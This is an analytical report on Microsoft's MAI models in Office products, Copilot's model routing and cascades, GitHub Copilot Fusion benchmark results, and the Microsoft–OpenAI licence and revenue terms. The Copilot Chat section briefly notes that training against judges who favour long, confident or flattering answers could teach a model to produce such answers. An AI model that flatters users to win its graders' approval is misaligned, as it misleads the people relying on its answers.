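Microsoft has published much less about its own models in Outlook, PowerPoint and Copilot Chat than about the one in Excel. An MAI model was probably answering some Outlook prompts by July 2026, but Microsoft has released no figures on how well it performed. PowerPoint uses an MAI model to generate images. As of July, Microsoft also planned to train MAI language models for PowerPoint and Copilot Chat, but by early December it had not confirmed launching either.

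### Outlook

Accounts from July conflict on whether Outlook was already using MAI models. Bloomberg's anonymous source and Nadella both said it was, while Microsoft AI listed Outlook among the products to which it was still extending its training method. ITPro also reported that Microsoft had piloted the models in Outlook, but it was reporting on Nadella's article, so it isn't a separate source.

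Both accounts could be true if a model Microsoft had trained for another purpose was already answering Outlook prompts. MAI-Code-1-Flash is the obvious candidate, because Microsoft was already running a version of it in Excel.

Outlook's software may have made it easy for Microsoft to try its Excel model on email. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Draft, edit and format emails conversationally with Copilot in Outlook* (2026), an entry in Microsoft's public list of new features, describes an email-drafting tool that was reaching Mac users in May. The tool runs on "the same agentic capabilities available in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint". If Outlook and Excel share most of the software around the model, Microsoft would have had little new to build. This is a guess, because the entry doesn't name a model.

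MAI models may also have handled very few Outlook prompts. Bloomberg's figure of tens of thousands of prompts a week covered Excel and Outlook together. If the total was 50,000 and Outlook's share was 2%, for example, the models handled 1,000 Outlook prompts a week. One person at Microsoft could fairly call that an early result, while another could leave it out of a post about finished work. It is less likely that Nadella made a mistake, because Bloomberg's source had named Outlook sixteen days earlier.

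Microsoft's Excel result is weak evidence of how well an MAI model would handle email. Suppose a manager asks Copilot to summarise a thread of 14 messages about a delivery. The early messages give the date as March 12, and the eleventh moves it to March 19. A summary with the old date would still read well, and the manager might notice the error only when the goods failed to arrive. Microsoft could test for this by writing threads with known facts and counting how many of those facts the summaries get right. For drafts, it could measure how much people edit them before sending.

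Language is another open question, because many companies write their email in several languages and MAI-Code-1-Flash officially supports only English.

### PowerPoint's pictures and its slides

PowerPoint uses an image model to draw or edit pictures and a language model to build the slides. The language model reads the source material, selects the content for each slide, writes the text and lays it out with PowerPoint's tools. Microsoft has moved some of the image work to its own MAI models, and its July plan concerned the language model.

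The image model, MAI-Image-2.5, was in PowerPoint by June 2, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*. Microsoft AI wrote there that people could use it to generate "presentation-ready visuals and slides", which is a little confusing. An image model can draw a picture of a slide, but nobody can click on a heading in that picture and correct it. Making ordinary, editable slides calls for a language model.

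Nadella's figure of up to 84% lower chip costs in PowerPoint applies only to "image-to-image" work, in which the model starts from an existing picture, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*. The savings are relative to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, a comparison Suleyman has also made. The 84% is the best case, and Microsoft hasn't published the average.

The percentage saving on a whole presentation would be even smaller. If pictures accounted for 20% of a presentation's chip costs (a hypothetical figure), cutting their cost by 84% would reduce the total by about 17%. The language model would still account for most of the remaining cost.

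Office Watch, a site that covers Microsoft's office programs, provides some outside evidence on quality in *PowerPoint AI Images Tested* (2026). It gave the image models in PowerPoint's menu the same prompt, for a street protest with three signs, each with a different slogan, to test spelling as well as drawing. The menu, which only business customers get, offered MAI Image 2.5 Flash, two OpenAI models, Flux.2 Flex from Black Forest Labs, and an automatic setting.

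Office Watch had "a lot of trouble getting any image at all" from MAI. It suspected a shortage of computing capacity, which it found surprising for a model that Microsoft promotes as efficient. It judged the model decent at product shots and plain backgrounds but poor at complex diagrams and dense text, and recommended GPT-Image-2 for slides with a lot of words. Office Watch tried only one prompt, and the errors may have been temporary. The menu also listed the cheaper Flash version, while Microsoft's 84% is for MAI-Image-2.5, so the two results may be for different models.

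Microsoft has since improved its image models. On November 17 it released MAI Image 2.7, which led Artificial Analysis's image-editing ranking with 1,215 points, four ahead of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6, as 杨 (2026) reported on the Chinese news site DoNews. On the Elo scale that such rankings normally use, a four-point lead is almost a tie, and people would prefer Microsoft's picture about 50.6% of the time. The price matters more, since Microsoft put it at about a fifth of GPT Image 2.6's. Microsoft released the model first to developers, as a public preview in Foundry.

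Nothing comparable exists for the language model. Slides are probably easier to grade than conversation but harder to grade than spreadsheets. Software can check whether the text fits its box, the figures match the source document and the deck follows the company's template, but it can't easily check whether a slide makes the argument the presenter needed.

### Why Copilot Chat is harder to cover

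Microsoft trained its Excel model on tasks that a grader could score. That works best when most requests are of a few kinds. Formulas alone made up 67.5% of the collection of spreadsheet tasks that Uniyal and colleagues drew on, so practice on formulas would cover about two-thirds of the work. Requests to Copilot Chat are more varied, and include questions about contracts, travel plans, awkward emails and last week's meeting. If the most common kinds each made up 5% of the total, Microsoft would need 14 sets of tasks and graders to cover the same share. Each further set would cover fewer requests, because the remaining kinds would be rarer.

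Grading is a bigger obstacle. In the payroll example, a grader can change an employee's hours and see whether the pay changes. No such test exists for a request like "make this sound less defensive". Microsoft could ask people or another AI model to choose the better of two answers, but either judge may favor long, confident or flattering answers, and training would then teach the model to write more of them.

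Excel also returns an error when a formula is broken, which gives the model a chance to fix it. A wrong statement about employment law triggers no such error, so it stays in the conversation until somebody notices.

A small model stores fewer facts than a large one. Copilot can make up for some of this by fetching the company's own documents, but the model still has to choose what to search for and recognise when a document is out of date. The difficulty of a request is also harder to judge in advance. "Should we renew the lease?" is a short question that might need a careful reading of forty pages, and a conversation that starts with a spelling query can end with a question like that.

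Microsoft could still train a small, cheap model for the many chat requests that are routine, such as shortening a paragraph or listing the decisions from a meeting. Companies that use AI for a single process are doing something similar. Nadella told investors in October that Unilever first used a frontier model in its system for orders and disputes, then moved to an MAI model trained on records of the system's work.

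For the rest, Microsoft would probably need a larger general model. In the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, Nadella said that MAI-Base-2 would be the basis for the company's next thinking, code and cyber models. A thinking model built on it would suit Copilot Chat better than a coding model. But MAI-Base-2 uses 80 billion parameters for each token, 16 times as many as MAI-Code-1-Flash, so Microsoft would lose much of the saving that made the small model attractive.

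### Speech and images went first

Microsoft has moved faster where a model does one narrow job with sound or pictures. Bing Image Creator now uses Microsoft's own image model by default for all its work, a more complete replacement than Microsoft has announced for text in any Office program. Microsoft AI listed several others in the same post as the PowerPoint figure:

| Product | Job | Result Microsoft reported |
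|---|---|---|
| OneDrive, for storing files | Editing photos | 26% higher save rate; 2.5 times the efficiency |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center, for call centres | Speaking to callers | Chip costs down by up to 89% |
| Dragon Copilot, for doctors | Transcribing consultations in 58 languages | Half as many errors in most languages |

Transcription shows why these jobs are easier to hand over. The standard measure is the word error rate:

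word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

If a doctor dictates 200 words and the transcript has five wrong, two missing and one added, the word error rate is 8 ÷ 200, or 4%. Microsoft can run thousands of recordings through the old and new models and compare their error rates in an afternoon. The model converts speech to text, so engineers can replace it without changing much else. Transcription doesn't require it to plan, use tools or infer the user's goal.

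A transcript can score well and still contain a serious error, because the formula gives a missing "the" the same weight as "hypotension" in place of "hypertension". Microsoft's result for Dragon Copilot comes from internal tests and gives only the relative reduction in errors, so the error rate could have fallen from 20% to 10% or from 4% to 2%. Dragon Copilot processed 28 million patient encounters in a quarter, but the new model supports the product's multilingual work, so that total doesn't show how many encounters the model transcribed.

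The OneDrive result is useful because it comes from customers' behavior. The save rate is presumably the share of edited photos that people keep, and most people can tell at a glance whether an edit has worked. The time within which 95% of requests finish also fell by about a quarter. Microsoft did not name the model it had replaced.

Microsoft AI put the call-centre saving at "up to 89%", but Nadella left out "up to" when he told investors in July about an "89% reduction", according to Microsoft's transcript. Neither named the earlier voice model. The saving is also a poor guide to Outlook or Copilot Chat, where the work is different and a cheaper answer can cost more in total if the user has to ask again.

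Teams is further behind. Suleyman said at Build in June that Microsoft was integrating its transcription model into Teams, and Office Watch's *Microsoft quietly swaps the AI inside Excel and Outlook* put the model's arrival a few months after July. By December, Microsoft had not confirmed that the model was transcribing Teams meetings.

### What had shipped by December 2026

In his prepared remarks on the October 28 earnings call, Nadella gave results for MAI models in GitHub Copilot, security and medical transcription, but no figure for Excel, Outlook or PowerPoint. He also said that Maia 200, Microsoft's own chip, was producing up to 1.7 times as many tokens per watt in Teams and Copilot. That isn't evidence of a change of model, because the chip runs OpenAI's models as well as MAI ones.

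| Product | MAI model | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook | Text model, not named | Some use in July; no later figures |
| PowerPoint, pictures | MAI-Image-2.5 | In use since June |
| PowerPoint, slides and text | None named | Planned in July; launch not confirmed |
| Copilot Chat | None named | Planned in July; launch not confirmed |
| Teams | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Integration under way in June; launch not confirmed |

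MAI Work Flash could change several of these entries. TrustList describes it as a model for Microsoft 365 products, which might mean Outlook, PowerPoint and chat, or only Excel. This will remain unclear until Microsoft names the products and tasks.

At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft revealed more about changes to the products than about the models behind them. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features, of which 76 were available immediately, most of them for Azure. For Microsoft 365 users, the main additions were a new home page in the Copilot app and Office in Copilot, which *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Constantin, 2026) also reported.

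Office in Copilot makes the July plan harder to follow. A user can now start in the chat window and finish with a spreadsheet or slides. If the Excel model builds the spreadsheet, Microsoft could truthfully say that Copilot's chat uses MAI, even if a model from OpenAI or Anthropic wrote all the chat replies.

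## How Copilot picks a model for each task

Copilot can use several companies' models at once because its harness is separate from them. According to Microsoft's transcript of the July 29 call, Nadella said the context, the memory and the "action space" (the set of things a model can do) are also separate from the models. A router can then choose a model for each request, sending routine work to an MAI model and the rest to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

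GitHub Copilot is the best public evidence that this design works. GitHub runs more than 20 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and MAI families in one harness. When it tested the harness with different models, it ran each combination at least five times because results varied between runs. GPT models gave the best value, while Claude Opus solved the most tasks but cost more.

### What still has to change

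Replacing a model can mean rewriting the instructions that Copilot sends with every request, because engineers adjust the wording to suit a particular model. An instruction to check every result might prevent careless errors in one model but make another use thousands of tokens rechecking a simple sum.

Tools cause similar problems because a new model may not have been trained to use them, as MAI-Code-1-Flash was. Engineers can rewrite a tool's description, change the format it accepts or train the new model to use it.

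The tests may also need new cases. If engineers wrote them while one model was in use, they mostly cover that model's mistakes. Suppose the old model often misread dates, so half the spreadsheet tests involve dates. A new model that reads dates perfectly but sometimes overwrites people's notes could score higher than the old one and still do more damage.

Customers can also come to depend on how a model usually does a task. If one model always puts its summary on a new sheet, a finance team might build its monthly report around that sheet. Switching to a model that puts an equally good summary beside the data would break the report, and accuracy tests would not reveal the problem.

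### The routing rule

A router estimates how hard a request is, predicts how well each model would handle it, and picks the cheapest model that is good enough. As a formula:

chosen model = the cheapest model m for which Q(m, request) ≥ T

Q is the predicted chance that a model will do the task well, and T is the lowest chance Microsoft will accept. If no model's Q reaches T, the router can pick the model with the highest Q.

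Here is an invented example with two requests in Excel and a threshold of 90%:

| Model | Cost per request | Q for totalling a column | Q for rebuilding a cash-flow forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 cent | 96% | 40% |
| Medium | 4 cents | 97% | 75% |
| Frontier | 10 cents | 98% | 92% |

The router sends the column request to the small model and the forecast request to the frontier model. If 80% of requests go to the small model and 20% to the frontier model, the average cost is 2.8 cents per request, compared with 10 cents for using the frontier model every time.

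The share of Copilot's requests that goes to MAI models depends partly on where Microsoft sets the threshold. If Microsoft raised it to 97%, the medium model would replace the small one for column totals, at four times the cost, and succeed on one more request in every hundred. The small model would then get no requests, even though its performance hadn't changed.

The router's predictions are the weak point. "Fix this formula" could mean adding a missing bracket or untangling twelve linked sheets, so the router has to analyze the workbook as well as the request. If it misclassified one in ten of the forecasts as easy and sent them to the small model, overall success would fall by only about one percentage point, and the average cost would fall to 2.6 cents. Judged by cost alone, this mistake would look like an improvement, so Microsoft has to measure quality separately on difficult requests.

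### Trying the cheap model first

A router can also use a cascade, in which a cheap model attempts the task first and a stronger model takes over if the result fails a check. This relies less on predicting the task's difficulty, but it needs a reliable check.

Suppose Copilot receives 1,000 requests. A small model gets 700 right, and a frontier model would get those 700 and another 200 right. The check costs half a cent per request. It catches 80% of the small model's failures but also wrongly rejects 10% of its good answers. With the same prices as before:

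| Method | Correct answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 700 | $10 |
| Frontier model only | 900 | $100 |
| Cascade | 860 | $46 |
| Cascade with a perfect check | 900 | $45 |

The cascade costs less than half as much as the frontier model but gets 40 fewer answers right. The frontier model would have corrected all 40 mistakes if the check had caught them. A better check would therefore improve quality more here than a better frontier model would, unless the new model could solve some of the 100 requests that both models fail.

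Cascades suit programming because software can often check the answer by running tests on the code, which isn't possible for a draft email. They can be slow, though, because a user whose request goes to the stronger model also has to wait for the first attempt and the check.

### Auto mode and the 90% figure

In October, Nadella said that users left the choice of model to Copilot, through auto mode, for 90% of Copilot queries (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*). The router can then pick a model from any supplier, so this figure doesn't show how many queries MAI models answered. If the router sent 5% of auto-mode queries to MAI models, those queries would make up 4.5% of all Copilot queries, and if it sent half, they would make up 45%.

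When Microsoft added automatic model selection to VS Code in September 2025, it prioritised Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 over OpenAI's GPT-5 for most users (Çelebi, 2025, *Microsoft’s deal with OpenAI in question as they trusted Anthropic*).

GitHub Copilot has its own auto mode, and more than half of paying users let GitHub choose the model. Auto mode handled more than 9 billion requests in June 2026, according to IT Brief UK. At that volume, sending another 1% of requests to an MAI model would give it about 90 million more a month. A small change to the router could therefore move more work to MAI models than a well-publicised launch.

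On the October call, Nadella said that MAI-Cyber powered over 40% of the scans in one of Microsoft's security scanners, at 18% lower cost per scan. He gave no equivalent figure for Copilot.

### Copilot Fusion

GitHub's newest router, Copilot Fusion, can use several models on one task. It combines auto mode with an earlier experiment called HydraFusion, and GitHub (2026) released it on October 28. Users set the effort level to Standard, High or Max, and Fusion chooses the models and how they work together. GitHub charges the normal rate for each model Fusion uses, with a temporary 30% discount on paid plans.

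Fusion has three ways of working:

- Single: one model does the whole task.
- Cascade: a cheaper model tries first, and a stronger one starts afresh if the result fails a check.
- Critique: one model writes a draft, another reviews it, and the first revises its work if necessary.

GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes how the experimental version scored each request on the reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use it needed, then chose the simplest workflow that it predicted would meet the quality bar. When one model critiqued another's work, the reviewer came from a different model family, presumably because related models are more likely to miss the same errors. The reviewer had no tools, so it couldn't change the code it was reviewing. If the user cancelled the work or the result failed validation, HydraFusion left the project's code unchanged.

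GitHub used an automated method called beam search to find the rules for choosing a workflow. Beam search builds many candidates in stages and keeps only the best few at each one. GitHub compared the candidates with a fixed baseline on quality, cost and types of failure.

MAI models have a small part in Fusion. On November 17, GitHub (2026) added MAI Code 2 to Standard, the level for everyday work, an OpenAI model to High, and an Anthropic model to Max. Most of Fusion's published results are for Max, so they are evidence about combining OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and don't show that an MAI model can replace either company's.

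### Where "40% faster and 77% cheaper" comes from

Nadella told investors on October 28 that Fusion delivered "frontier-level quality up to 40% faster and at up to 77% lower cost", though the speed and cost figures come from different tests.

GitHub reports that Fusion Max took 40% less time than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running Opus 5.5 at its highest setting. That comparison used the Coding Agent Index, a set of three benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis. The 77% saving comes from GitHub's own tests on another benchmark, DeepSWE. Franzen (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* that this was the largest saving GitHub found, not the average.

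Artificial Analysis' independent evaluation, *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026), found that Fusion Max cost an average of $5.59 a task, about 51% less than Claude Code with Opus 5.5 at $11.42. Fusion Max scored 60 and Claude Code scored 62. Devin Fusion, a rival system that also combines models, scored 62 at $8.00 a task.

"Frontier-level" is a fair description of Fusion's overall score, but its results varied by test. Fusion scored 71 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, which gave it a slight lead. On FrontierCode, which involves changing real code, it scored 51 to Claude Code's 56.

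Later in the same call, Nadella praised Fusion's place in the Artificial Analysis ranking and then changed the figures to 45% faster and 75% cheaper. A listener could easily have thought that Artificial Analysis had measured the 75% saving.

Fusion saved money mainly by using fewer tokens. It used 7.2 million per task, about half as many as Claude Code with Opus 5.5. Dividing cost by tokens gives almost the same price for both, about 78 cents per million for Fusion and 79 cents for Claude Code. Artificial Analysis compared two complete products, so some of the savings may come from GitHub's harness rather than the router. Running Opus 5.5 alone in GitHub's harness on the same tasks would separate the two effects.

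GitHub made a comparison of that kind for HydraFusion, with the same tools and limits for every model. These are the main results for both systems:

| System and test | Compared with | Cost | Quality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HydraFusion, TerminalBench 2.1 | Opus 5 | 67% lower | 4.9 points higher | GitHub |
| HydraFusion, DeepSWE | Opus 5 | 36% lower | 1.5 points lower | GitHub |
| HydraFusion, CheckpointBench | Opus 5 | 65% lower | 0.1 points lower | GitHub |
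| Fusion High and Max, DeepSWE | Similar frontier setups | Up to 77% lower | Up to 8.7 points higher | GitHub |
| Fusion Max, Coding Agent Index 2.0 | Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 51% lower | 2 points lower | Artificial Analysis |
| Fusion Max, Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Opus 5.5 | 57% lower | 5.4 points higher | Public leaderboard, reported by GitHub |

HydraFusion's results are probably too favorable because GitHub repeatedly adjusted the system on the same three benchmarks and then published the best version. One of those benchmarks, DeepSWE, was later the source of the 77% figure for Fusion. CheckpointBench should be the most realistic of the three because GitHub built it from real Copilot sessions, but outsiders can't check it.

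The Terminal-Bench 4.1 result is encouraging because it comes from a public leaderboard, but the test is small. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* describes a version with 66 tasks, where 5.4 points equals between three and four tasks.

By early December, Fusion Max led the next version of the Coding Agent Index with a score of 60, one point ahead of Google's Antigravity tool running Gemini 4 Neon. According to 凤凰网科技's *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026), Fusion Max cost $4.13 a task, compared with $12.61 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5 at its highest setting. Nadella now advertised savings of up to 67%, which this time matched the independent test. The lead is narrow, since a tool could gain one point by solving two more of the 66 command-line tasks. The score also doesn't show that Fusion had improved since October, because the benchmarks had changed.

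### The case for replaceable models

Price is the strongest argument for being able to change models. In October, Nadella said customers should want Anthropic and OpenAI to compete for their work "not once a quarter, but for every task". A supplier that raises its prices can lose routine requests the same day. The router also spares developers from having to switch models by hand. An AT&T engineer said in GitHub's announcement that developers used to pick a powerful model for a complex task and forget to switch back. He credited Fusion Standard with better token efficiency but gave no figures.

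A second supplier also helps during an outage. If each of two suppliers is unavailable 0.5% of the time, a product that depends on one of them is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for about a minute. But some failures would affect both, such as a fault in the router or in a data centre they share. The second supplier would also need enough spare chips to take on the extra work.

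Nadella's argument about refusals is strongest in security. Someone cleaning up after an attack may need a model to examine malicious code, and a cautious model may refuse because the request resembles an attacker's, while another model might help. But some refusals are correct, and a router that tried each model until one agreed would refuse only the requests that every model refused. Microsoft would need to decide which refusals should be final. Artificial Analysis now tracks how often coding agents refuse tasks on safety grounds, which should make the problem easier to measure.

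### The case against

The main drawback for users is inconsistent results. Two colleagues who make the same request may get different layouts, levels of detail or mistakes because the router picked different models. This matters much more for a monthly report that has to look the same each time than for a quick summary. People also learn what to check in a particular model's work, and that knowledge is less useful when the model keeps changing.

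Testing also becomes much harder. With eight models, there are eight ways to use one model alone, plus 56 possible cascades and 56 possible critiques, because it matters which model goes first. Running each of these 120 arrangements five times on 300 tasks would take 180,000 runs. GitHub can rule out most combinations in advance, but every new model adds more to test.

Long conversations also complicate the choice, because suppliers usually charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, and a new model has to read the whole conversation from the start. If a model charges $5 per million input tokens, with a 90% discount for text it has already read, rereading a 100,000-token conversation costs 5 cents. A model at half the price, but with no discount yet, would charge 25 cents. Switching could still save money over many more messages, but a router that compared only listed prices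 would overlook the lost discount.

GitHub recommended HydraFusion mainly for tasks that a developer could hand over in a single prompt, and said it would work on longer sessions next. Much office work takes more than one prompt. A user may spend an hour with Copilot on one spreadsheet, changing the request several times, and each time the router has to decide whether switching to a cheaper model is worthwhile.

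## What Microsoft still gets from OpenAI

OpenAI's models are unusually cheap for Microsoft because it has a licence to run them on its own machines through 2032. Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI and now earns more from OpenAI each quarter than from Xbox. These ties help explain why Microsoft used OpenAI's models more in Copilot during 2026, while it was introducing its own.

### The investments and the October 2025 agreement

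Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more in 2021 and 2023. It committed $13 billion in total and had paid $11.7 billion of this by the end of 2025, according to a summary of Microsoft's accounts by Game Industry Library (2026). CentrumXP reported that the amount paid had reached $11.9 billion by the time of Microsoft's 2026 annual report.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Microsoft's announcement of the new terms, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025), valued its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI at about $135 billion, more than ten times what Microsoft had committed.

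Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, gives a much smaller figure of $12.0 billion for OpenAI and all of Microsoft's other equity-method investments combined. Under the equity method, a company records its share of another company's profits and losses instead of the market value of its shares. Microsoft recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion on OpenAI for the year, after a loss of $4.8 billion the year before. Most of the gain came from the reorganisation, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had become profitable.

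The October agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Copilot depends on these rights, which cover the models' weights, their architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning them. Microsoft can therefore run a GPT model in its own data centres and adapt it to its products.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models, were due to end sooner, either at the end of 2030 or when an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The research rights also covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use. These rights may have given Suleyman access to the technical information he used in October 2026 to compare MAI-Base-2 with the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

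The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Microsoft had released MAI-1-preview two months earlier, but it could now aim for the most advanced models. A limit on computing power would apply if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before the panel had confirmed that AGI existed. Microsoft did not disclose the limit, but said it was well above the computing power then used to train leading models. The published terms therefore suggest that Microsoft could have built its MAI models on OpenAI's work but chose to train them without OpenAI's outputs.

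OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it bid for OpenAI's computing contracts before other cloud companies could take them.

### The April 2026 amendment

OpenAI soon made a deal with Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. It planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft.

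The two companies then amended their agreement on April 27. Microsoft (2026) published the main points in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Through 2030, or until AGI | Not mentioned |
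| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI from its revenue | Not mentioned | Ended |
| Where OpenAI can offer its products | Azure only for API products, any cloud for others | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |

(An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests to a model.)

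OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue under this arrangement, according to the news article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The companies haven't disclosed the cap, so the payments could stop well before the end of 2030.

The amendment made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft more certain. Under the October terms, a decision by the panel could have ended them at any time, and AI was improving fast enough to make that a real risk. The payments now continue whatever OpenAI's technology achieves. Microsoft didn't say whether the panel could still end the research rights early.

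The loss of exclusivity matters more for Copilot. Amazon and Google can now offer their customers OpenAI's models, so a rival office assistant could run on the same model as Copilot. Microsoft therefore has more reason to compete on price and on the software around the model, and its MAI models could help with both.

### Why there is no extra charge

In 2025 Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office, proposed paying Anthropic for models to improve Copilot. Judson Althoff, the commercial chief, objected to the price, partly because Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. *Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises The Information's October 2026 report on the disagreement.

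"No extra cost" means no charge for each use. A company without such a licence pays for each request to a GPT model, at a price that covers computing, model development and the seller's profit. Microsoft runs its own copy of the model on its own chips, so it pays only for the computing. In effect, it paid for the rest through its investments, and it still owns the shares it bought.

At Build, Suleyman claimed that the Excel model was up to ten times as efficient as GPT-5.4. The claim relied on OpenAI's public prices, so it may overstate Microsoft's savings. For example, if OpenAI charged other customers 10 cents for a request that took 4 cents of computing, Microsoft would pay only the 4 cents. An MAI model that needed 1 cent of computing would cost a tenth of what outside customers pay OpenAI, but a quarter of what Microsoft pays, saving Microsoft 3 cents per request rather than 9.

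Computing is still a large expense, especially while chips are scarce. Better chips and software reduce this cost for OpenAI's models as well as Microsoft's own. In July, Microsoft told investors that it had quadrupled, since the start of the year, the amount of Copilot work its systems could handle. Its own Maia 200 chip gave 30% better performance per dollar than the newest other hardware it had.

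Microsoft probably pays OpenAI for some of Copilot's requests. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would run the model itself and also use it through OpenAI's API. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), said that using the API would bring new models to Copilot faster. OpenAI runs the models behind its API and normally charges for using them. Neither company has published the price Microsoft pays or the share of Copilot requests that go through the API.

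If OpenAI charges its usual rates, Microsoft has a financial reason to move these requests to its own data centres as soon as it has the capacity. If the 20% revenue share applied to Microsoft's own purchases, Microsoft would get back 20 cents of every dollar it spent on the API until OpenAI reached the cap.

### When the discount ends

Bloomberg has remarked that Microsoft's discount is temporary. The licence runs through 2032, about six years from December 2026. After that, Microsoft would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's latest models, and OpenAI could ask for close to the price other customers pay.

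Microsoft hasn't said whether it can keep running older OpenAI models after 2032. Even if it can, that right would quickly lose its value. Copilot got GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, so a model from 2032 could be badly out of date by 2034.

The same invented prices show how in-house models reduce the risk. Suppose that 80% of requests are routine enough for a small MAI model and 20% need a frontier model, and that Anthropic also charges 10 cents:

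| | Cost per request with the licence | Cost per request without it |
|---|---|---|
| Small MAI model | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| OpenAI frontier model | 4 cents | 10 cents |
| Anthropic frontier model | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Average if OpenAI handles everything | 4 cents | 10 cents |
| Average if MAI handles 80% and OpenAI 20% | 1.6 cents | 2.8 cents |

Losing the licence would add 6 cents to the cost of the average request if OpenAI's models handled every request, but only 1.2 cents if the MAI model handled the routine ones.

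Microsoft would also have more bargaining power, since OpenAI can't ask as much from a customer that can move most of its work elsewhere. That makes it worth developing MAI models years before the licence ends, even for tasks where the immediate saving is small.

Until then, the licence gives Microsoft a reason to prefer OpenAI's models to Anthropic's. Based on the table, a router that picks the cheapest adequate model would send easy requests to MAI and hard ones to OpenAI. It would use Anthropic's model only when OpenAI's wasn't good enough.

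### OpenAI's gains in Copilot

On July 9, two days after Bloomberg's report on Excel and Outlook, GPT-5.6 became the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot. OpenAI listed Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork as the products covered, but not Outlook. Microsoft was unlikely to be reacting to the report, because a change across five products takes longer than two days to prepare.

IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* reported that GPT-5.6 replaced Anthropic's Claude, which Microsoft had made the default in several of the same programs two months earlier. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI defined "preferred" in its announcement. It presumably means that Copilot uses the model unless the user or the router picks another, so Copilot could still send some Excel requests to an MAI model.

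According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft said it had also worked with OpenAI to optimise GPT-5.6 for office work. GPT-5.6 therefore shares the MAI models' advantage of being tuned for Copilot, although Microsoft has more control over how it trains its own models.

In August, Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI engineering group, similarly told engineers in a memo to use GPT-5.6 Sol most of the time in GitHub Copilot. He said using it for more of the work would give Microsoft better value for its spending on tokens, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*, which cited CNBC.

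The memo is awkward for Microsoft, which was promoting MAI-Code-1-Flash to outside developers at the time. Parikh wanted to save money, and the MAI model would have been even cheaper to run, but he may have thought a small model wasn't good enough for most of what Microsoft's engineers do. He was probably trying mainly to cut spending on other companies' models, since GitHub Copilot also offers models from Anthropic, Google and others.

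By October, Copilot's agent mode was also using OpenAI's models more. This mode, now the default, has models reason for longer about tasks in the Office programs and uses both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Parekh's summary, Lamanna increased the use of OpenAI's models as they caught up with Anthropic's, because Microsoft could run OpenAI's models without paying a supplier.

Microsoft already had the discount in 2025, but Lamanna argued for paying Anthropic anyway because its models did better in demonstrations on Excel calculations and PowerPoint design. The discount became decisive only once OpenAI's models were about as good. If Anthropic pulled ahead again, Microsoft might well move the work back. Lamanna has warned against what he calls "model monogamy", which would tailor Copilot too closely to one model's behavior, so he has reason to keep that option open.

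MAI models were taking over some routine requests, where a small model can be good enough, while OpenAI's models were taking over harder work from Anthropic's. OpenAI could have gained more work from Anthropic than it lost to MAI, but Microsoft hasn't published any supplier's share of Copilot requests, so there is no way to check.

Microsoft has also kept adding new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its list of Copilot announcements, it added Claude Opus 5 on July 24, Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, and the GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 later in September.

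### OpenAI as a customer

OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing and gives it a share of revenue. In the year to June 2026 these payments came to $24.1 billion, which Microsoft disclosed for the first time in its annual report. Zitron quotes the disclosure in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*. In the same filing, Microsoft reported that OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of June. Microsoft's total revenue for the year was $331.8 billion, so OpenAI provided 7.3% of it. That is consistent with Microsoft's statement in the filing that no single customer accounted for more than 10%.

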